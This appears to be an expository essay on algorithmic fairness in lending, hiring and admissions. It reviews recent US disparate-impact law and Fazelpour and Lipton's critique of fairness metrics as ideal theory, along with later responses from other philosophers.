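Federal agencies have turned against disparate-impact liability, the threat that made disparate learning processes (DLPs) attractive. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to eliminate its use as far as possible. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it writes, and it issued a final rule in April 2026. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued opinions on disparate impact under that Act and Title VII.

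These actions differ in legal force. A Justice Department opinion can guide federal agencies, but it does not bind the courts or repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue under that provision. The law on credit is less certain, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no explicit disparate-impact provision and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers such claims. States can also enforce their own laws.

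The legal risk of using a DLP has grown. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral-looking criteria deliberately used as substitutes for race or sex. The guidance is not binding, and its examples include diversity statements but not machine learning. Still, a DLP that gives weight to hair length only because women tend to have longer hair comes close to fitting that description. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, so men who lose places because of a DLP can sue on the same terms as women.

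An employer still has some legal reason to narrow a gap between groups without using separate cut-offs. A lender worried mainly about federal regulators has considerably less legal reason to do so. Neither can assume that leaving group membership out of the finished rule makes it legally safe.

### What lenders do instead

Lenders have long faced both kinds of liability, and they seem to prefer milder methods. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many study participants said that when a model showed disparate impact, they looked for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that performs about as well with less disparity. Most mainly removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

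This works because training involves chance. As *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains, models built by the same procedure can be equally accurate and still differ substantially in their disparate impact. The search is a DLP in a broad sense, since the lender uses group data to choose a model that does not take group membership as an input. But the tolerance of 1–2% limits how much performance the lender will give up for a smaller gap, much as a low λ would. Removing features also counters the incentive to collect proxies. Kim's argument fits this practice better than it fits a network trained under a heavy penalty, though on Bent's view even the choice among models would show intent.

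The search does not fix all the errors that can arise when a model cannot use group membership. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial-technology lender, found that the lender's risk estimates were miscalibrated, meaning they matched actual risk better for some groups than for others. Adding race and gender to the risk model could correct the errors, but the audit concludes that this would violate fair-lending law. Lenders also get little official help in deciding how far to search. One participant in *The Fair Lending Model* complained that regulators still offered no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on how to test for discrimination.

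## Fairness metrics as ideal theory

A lender who searches for a less discriminatory model still has to decide which disparity to reduce and how much performance to give up. Fazelpour and Lipton think computer scientists have approached this kind of decision in the wrong way, and that political philosophers had already identified the mistake.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

As Sahlgren explains in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), the philosopher John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming favorable circumstances and "strict compliance", meaning that nearly everyone does what justice demands. Non-ideal theory deals with societies that have a history of injustice and members who ignore their duties. Rawls put ideal theory first because it supplies a goal and a standard for judging existing societies.

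Later philosophers doubted that it could do either job. Amartya Sen argued that we don't need an account of perfect justice to see that one arrangement is better than another. He added that such an account isn't enough to compare them either, since two arrangements can fall equally far short of it in different respects. Charles Mills objected that theorists who start from an idealized society leave out racial oppression and so fail to understand it.

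Elizabeth Anderson showed how an ideal can mislead policymakers. Those who think a just society would ignore race may conclude that governments should stop using race in their decisions now. (Treatment parity applies much the same idea to a computer program.) But that would end policies meant to undo past discrimination, and ignoring race in an unequal society may never produce an equal one. Anderson would start from an actual complaint, find out what causes the problem, and then ask who should be "charged with correcting it". She would still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve the problem, and experience could refute them.

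### The argument

The argument of the 2020 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers start from an ideal of fair decisions, choose a metric for the distance from that ideal, and change the algorithm to reduce the distance.
2. This is ideal theory on a small scale.
3. Ideal theory, used this way, overlooks some injustices and distorts others, recommends misguided remedies, and does not say who must act.
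4. We should therefore expect fairness metrics to have the same faults.

The conclusion is an expectation based on an analogy. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, while a lender's metric covers one model, so the faults of ideal theory might not apply to the metric. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge the difference in scale and base their argument on particular cases.

### The judge who refuses everyone

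A judge who denied parole to every prisoner would satisfy impact parity, because the release rate would be 0% in every group. The error rates would match too, since the judge would wrongly hold all the prisoners in each group who would not have reoffended and wrongly release nobody. The share of refused prisoners who would have reoffended might differ between groups, but only because their base rates of reoffending did.

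Each prisoner still has a serious complaint that the judge ignored the facts of their case. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of wrong non-comparative, because we can recognize it without knowing how anyone else fared.

A defender of metrics could reply that designers usually maximize accuracy subject to parity, and that this judge's decisions would often be inaccurate. But accuracy is an average over all prisoners, and a high average does not mean that any particular prisoner got a proper hearing. The defender could also say that fairness is comparative by definition, and that the judge is unjust rather than unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people use the words this way, and that American constitutional law similarly separates equal protection from due process. This usage is reasonable, but it means a company cannot offer a good fairness score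 as evidence that it treats people justly.

Metrics can also miss comparative wrongs, because they compare only the groups that the designer has listed. If a manager marks down short or heavy employees in a job where height and weight don't matter, a metric for race and sex may not detect the bias. The designer can add height and weight to the list, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

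### Two gaps with different causes

Fazelpour and Lipton think two departures from impact parity at American universities call for different responses. Asian students are better represented than white students despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans, while Black students are less well represented than white students because of a history of discrimination. A designer who only wanted to close gaps would adjust admissions in both cases, and so would take places from Asian students even though Asian Americans have suffered discrimination.

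The p-% rule protects only the disadvantaged group, so it seems to escape this objection. But someone has to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged, and they must know some history to do so, because the admissions data alone would not be enough.

More sophisticated metrics are designed to trace causes. Suppose that sex affects people's education and education affects whether an employer hires them. A causal metric might estimate how much of the hiring gap runs through education, but it would not establish whether the employer has a duty to make up for what the schools did.

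### The admissions example again

The 2020 paper also returns to the graduate admissions study, in which a DLP raised women's admission rate without using sex as an input. Fazelpour and Lipton say it did this by favoring applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman applying in machine learning would be at a disadvantage because few women had applied in it before her, and future applicants would have a reason to avoid the field. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks add that applicants could misreport their interests. If enough of them did, the stated field would no longer indicate sex and the correction would stop working.

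The published evidence for this story is thin. The 2018 text says only that applicants' countries and interests affected the DLP's decisions, without naming these fields, and nobody observed applicants changing their plans. The mechanism is plausible, since the same one rewarded long hair in the hiring simulation. But the problem comes from combining parity with blindness. Group-specific thresholds could reach the same admission rates without rewarding anyone for choosing human-computer interaction. The example shows that a harmful remedy can score well on a metric, but it doesn't show that metrics lead to harmful remedies.

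### What the impossibility results mean

Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 that anyone who concludes from the theorems about conflicting parities that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Fazelpour and Lipton read the theorems differently. Statistical metrics depend on people's features, their group membership, their labels and the decisions made about them, and a decision-maker controls only the decisions. In the earlier example of two groups of defendants, the tool's designers could change whom it flagged, but they could not change the reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. The theorems therefore show that one decision-maker acting alone cannot remove every disparity at once. Many people acting over a longer period might do better. Fazelpour and colleagues cite a labor-market model by Hu and Yiling Chen in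 which a temporary policy that uses group membership leads to a stable state, which policies that ignore group membership can then maintain.

This is a helpful correction, but the 2020 paper goes too far in calling the theorems "a frank confirmation" that we do not live in an ideal world. The theorems require only that base rates differ, which can happen for reasons other than injustice. Young adults commit more crimes than pensioners and probably would in a just society too, so the same parities would conflict between age groups there.

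The theorems' lesson for philosophers is more secure. If closing one gap widens another, someone told to move closer to the ideal still doesn't know what to do, and needs some other reason for deciding which gap matters more. Sen had made the same point about whole societies, and the theorems give a precise example of it.

### Solutionism

Solutionism is the habit of offering technical fixes for problems that are not mainly technical. Fazelpour and Lipton worry that a company can go on using machine learning as before, pick a parity that its system satisfies, and treat the result as a certificate of fairness. They cite IBM, which said its open-source fairness toolkit could "examine, report, and mitigate discrimination and bias", and Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of impact parity alone. They also blame researchers,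 who had often called their metrics "definitions of fairness".

The charge against Pymetrics is stronger than the one against IBM, because Pymetrics claimed a result that no single parity could establish. IBM offered tools for measuring and reducing disparities, and Fazelpour and Lipton themselves consider metrics useful for finding disparities worth investigating.

Lipton has made the broader case in public. The abstract for Lipton's University of Toronto talk, *Fairness, Interpretability and the Dangers of Solutionism*, says that the outcomes models learn to predict are often "weak surrogates" for what people want, and that "error is seldom the right utility function". These objections apply to much of applied machine learning, with or without a fairness constraint. Lipton also joined Deborah Raji and Kristian Lum on a Carnegie Council (2020) panel about the gap between the "idealism" of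 AI ethics and reality.

Later evidence from hiring software supports the worry about certificates. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether their products predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. If a bookshelf raised men's and women's scores equally, the tool could pass a bias audit even though its scores depended partly on the video background.

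Narayanan is more cautious about whether fairness work does damage. Many scholars suggest that small fixes hold back deeper reform, but he considers this hard to test. The same caution applies to the 2020 paper's statement that metrics, when blindly optimized, are "as likely to cause harm as to mitigate it", because Fazelpour and Lipton present cases of harm but don't estimate how often it happens.

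### When only some employers comply

Ideal theorists often assume that everyone does their share. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a job market in which only some employers do.

The market has 50 employers, each of which hires 10 people a round, and 1,250 new applicants arrive every round. Applicants belong to group A or group B and have a score drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's mean score is 0.3 lower than group A's. Each person applies to one employer per round and gives up after ten failures. Non-compliant employers hire the ten highest scorers. Compliant employers give group B a share of jobs equal to either its share of the population (global parity) or its share of their own applicants (local parity).

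If people apply at random, the gain is proportional to the share of employers that comply. The results change when applicants move each round towards the type of employer that has been accepting more of their group. When group B was 25% of the population, under global parity, the first 80% of employers to comply produced only about half the possible gain. Compliant employers attracted more applicants from group B but still gave them only 25% of the jobs, while the other employers saw fewer of these applicants and hired fewer. When group B was half the population, the first 80% produced no gain.

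Local parity worked faster but divided the workforce. Compliance by the first 20% of employers made almost no difference, and the market reached parity when about 30% complied. Arithmetic explains most of this. When no employer complies, group B's hiring rate is about 75% of group A's, which gives group B 20% of the jobs. Once applicants have adapted, nearly everyone in group B applies to compliant employers and nearly everyone in group A applies elsewhere. If 20% of employers comply and hire only from group B, group B still has 20% of the jobs. If 25% comply, group B has 25% of the jobs, which is parity, but the non-compliant employers have nobody from group B.

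In the simulation, under global parity, applicants keep moving until their chances are the same at both types of employer. An auditor who compares each group's acceptance rate across employers may then see no difference between the two types, even though the compliant ones hire many more people from group B. An employer's score on a fairness metric can therefore depend on what its competitors do.

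Dai and colleagues say that the model is not realistic and does not support specific policies. It shows that 80% compliance can bring much less than 80% of the benefit, and that parity across a market can hide segregation within it. But it is too simple to estimate how large these effects are in practice. The gain at 80% compliance fell from half of the full benefit to none when only the size of group B changed, and the complete segregation disappeared when applicants had a mild, fixed preference instead of adapting. Real applicants also care about pay and location, and can apply to several employers at once.

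The results make an old philosophical question more concrete. Philosophers disagree about what the rest owe when some people neglect a shared duty: only their own share, the neglected share as well, or nothing. Employers that follow global parity do only their own share. Local parity lets them do more, but in this model it led to segregation.

### Judging the whole path

A rule's effects can also change over time. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a lending model by Lydia Liu and others in which defaulting on a loan lowers a borrower's credit score. After a single round of lending, a policy that satisfied a fairness metric could leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, and the lender could not tell which from its existing data.

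The political theorist Jon Elster concluded from problems like this that we should judge procedures instead of outcomes. On his view, institutions should remove known sources of bad decisions, such as prejudice, and then "let the chips fall where they may". Fazelpour and colleagues share Elster's doubts about prediction but reject his conclusion, because someone has to look at outcomes to notice when a good procedure has gone wrong. Even calling a habit of thought a bias assumes some standard for good decisions.

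They propose to judge an intervention by its trajectory, the whole path that a society takes afterward. A quick route to a decent result may be better than a slow route to an excellent one, depending on who suffers in the meantime. It can also be right to accept some early harm in order to learn, as doctors do in clinical trials. An intervention should also be robust, so that it works even if people behave somewhat differently than expected. In the simulated job market, global parity is fragile because it delivers its full benefit only when almost every employer complies. Any forecast depends on what the forecaster includes in the model. These choices involve values, so people with different perspectives should help make them.

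The proposal identifies things that a metric leaves out but gives no general method for weighing them. In one example from Fazelpour and colleagues, a company with racist customers must choose between two applicants for a sales job, and the better qualified one belongs to a minority. Ranking that person lower gives in to the racism, but ignoring the customers could expose the person to unfair performance reviews. Fazelpour and colleagues use the case to show that a metric for single decisions is inadequate, but they don't resolve it. They also quote a warning by Chouldechova and Aaron Roth that the predictions of such dynamic models are "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made", so a decision-maker who abandons a crude metric in favor of trajectories may end up relying on unreliable forecasts.

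### Whether a model needs standards of its own

Sahlgren responds to Fazelpour and Lipton and distinguishes six non-ideal approaches. Designers can work to remove recognized wrongs without defining fairness, rank the models they could build, or treat parity as a long-term goal. They can also study past injustices behind the data, what happens after a prediction, or how to act when others do not comply.

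A metric can be used to rank models without serving as an ideal. The lenders who build thousands of candidate models and choose the least discriminatory of the good ones are comparing feasible options, much as Sen recommended. They need a metric to do this, but they don't need to know what a perfectly fair model would look like. The second premise of the 2020 argument is therefore true of one common use of metrics, but not of all uses.

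Sahlgren also thinks that ideal and non-ideal work complement each other. Researchers can learn from idealizations, as physicists do from imaginary frictionless surfaces. Some fairness researchers only want to know what fairness in prediction means, so Fazelpour and Lipton describe the field too narrowly when they say that its tools are meant to produce just decisions in an unjust world. This is a good defense of theorists, but not of a company that sells a metric as proof of fairness.

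In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone defend moral standards for the model itself. They argue that a model is unjust if its designers could make it work better for groups that face systematic disadvantage without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged groups. Exam-monitoring software that works badly on darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal, likely fails this standard. The standard takes background injustice into account, so it avoids the complaint that metrics treat all gaps alike. It also gives engineers a definite responsibility and leaves decisions about outcomes to people with the authority to make them. In their conference handout, Lazar and Stone criticize the philosopher Brian Hedden's more abstract approach and do not mention Fazelpour or Lipton. But they reject the view that we should build just societies instead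 of just algorithms, and Fazelpour and Lipton come close to that view in their 2020 paper when they ask engineers to consider the whole social system.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues for a still wider view. Kasirzadeh imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother who faces eviction after a technology company has driven up local rents. The company's algorithm, which satisfies a fairness metric, grants her a loan. She is likely to end up deep in debt, and the rents stay high. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, Kasirzadeh calls this structural injustice, which can arise from many people acting within accepted rules. Fazelpour and Lipton ask "who discriminated?", and here the answer may be nobody. Young held that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it, and that their share depends on their power, privilege,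 interests and ability to organize. Her account gives more guidance than the 2020 paper on who must act, although it would not settle whether the company's engineers should approve Mandy's loan.

Narayanan, who like Kasirzadeh cites neither Fazelpour nor Lipton, asks whether it makes sense to call an algorithm fair. He thinks fairness belongs to the whole organization that makes the decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in largely white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. Within a single county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. Testing the risk scores alone would not have revealed this. A simple comparison of release rates would have, so the example is an objection to measuring only the model, not to measuring disparities.

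Narayanan also doubts that philosophers can settle how much disparity is acceptable. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighborhoods it said it had chosen for efficiency, and in one case white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in them. Narayanan would leave it to democratic politics to decide how far Amazon should go to make up for centuries of racial injustice. Fazelpour and Lipton leave such questions to human judgment but don't specify who should make them.

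### Guidance for a decision-maker

Fazelpour and Lipton, who criticize metrics for their "lack of practical guidance", offer some guidance of their own. Under their approach, an admissions office that admits few women should find out why before changing its algorithm. If reviewers mark women down, the office could correct the scores or retrain the reviewers. If few women apply, it could recruit more of them, and changing the cut-off might do little. This is good advice, and American employers may need the same information for legal reasons, because evidence that past ratings were biased is their best defense for adjusting scores.

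The paper's advice does not cover cases where the causes are uncertain or the remedies conflict. It does not specify how much evidence is enough, or what a lender should do with current applicants while investigating. It calls for "a coherent framework" for deciding when a decision-maker should intervene but does not supply one, and it never works through a real decision from complaint to remedy.

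Narayanan cites research that comes closer. To find out how dangerous a defendant must be to justify detention before trial, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk-assessment tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. Survey answers are a weak basis for valuing liberty, but the study gives courts a definite recommendation about where to set the threshold, without comparing groups.
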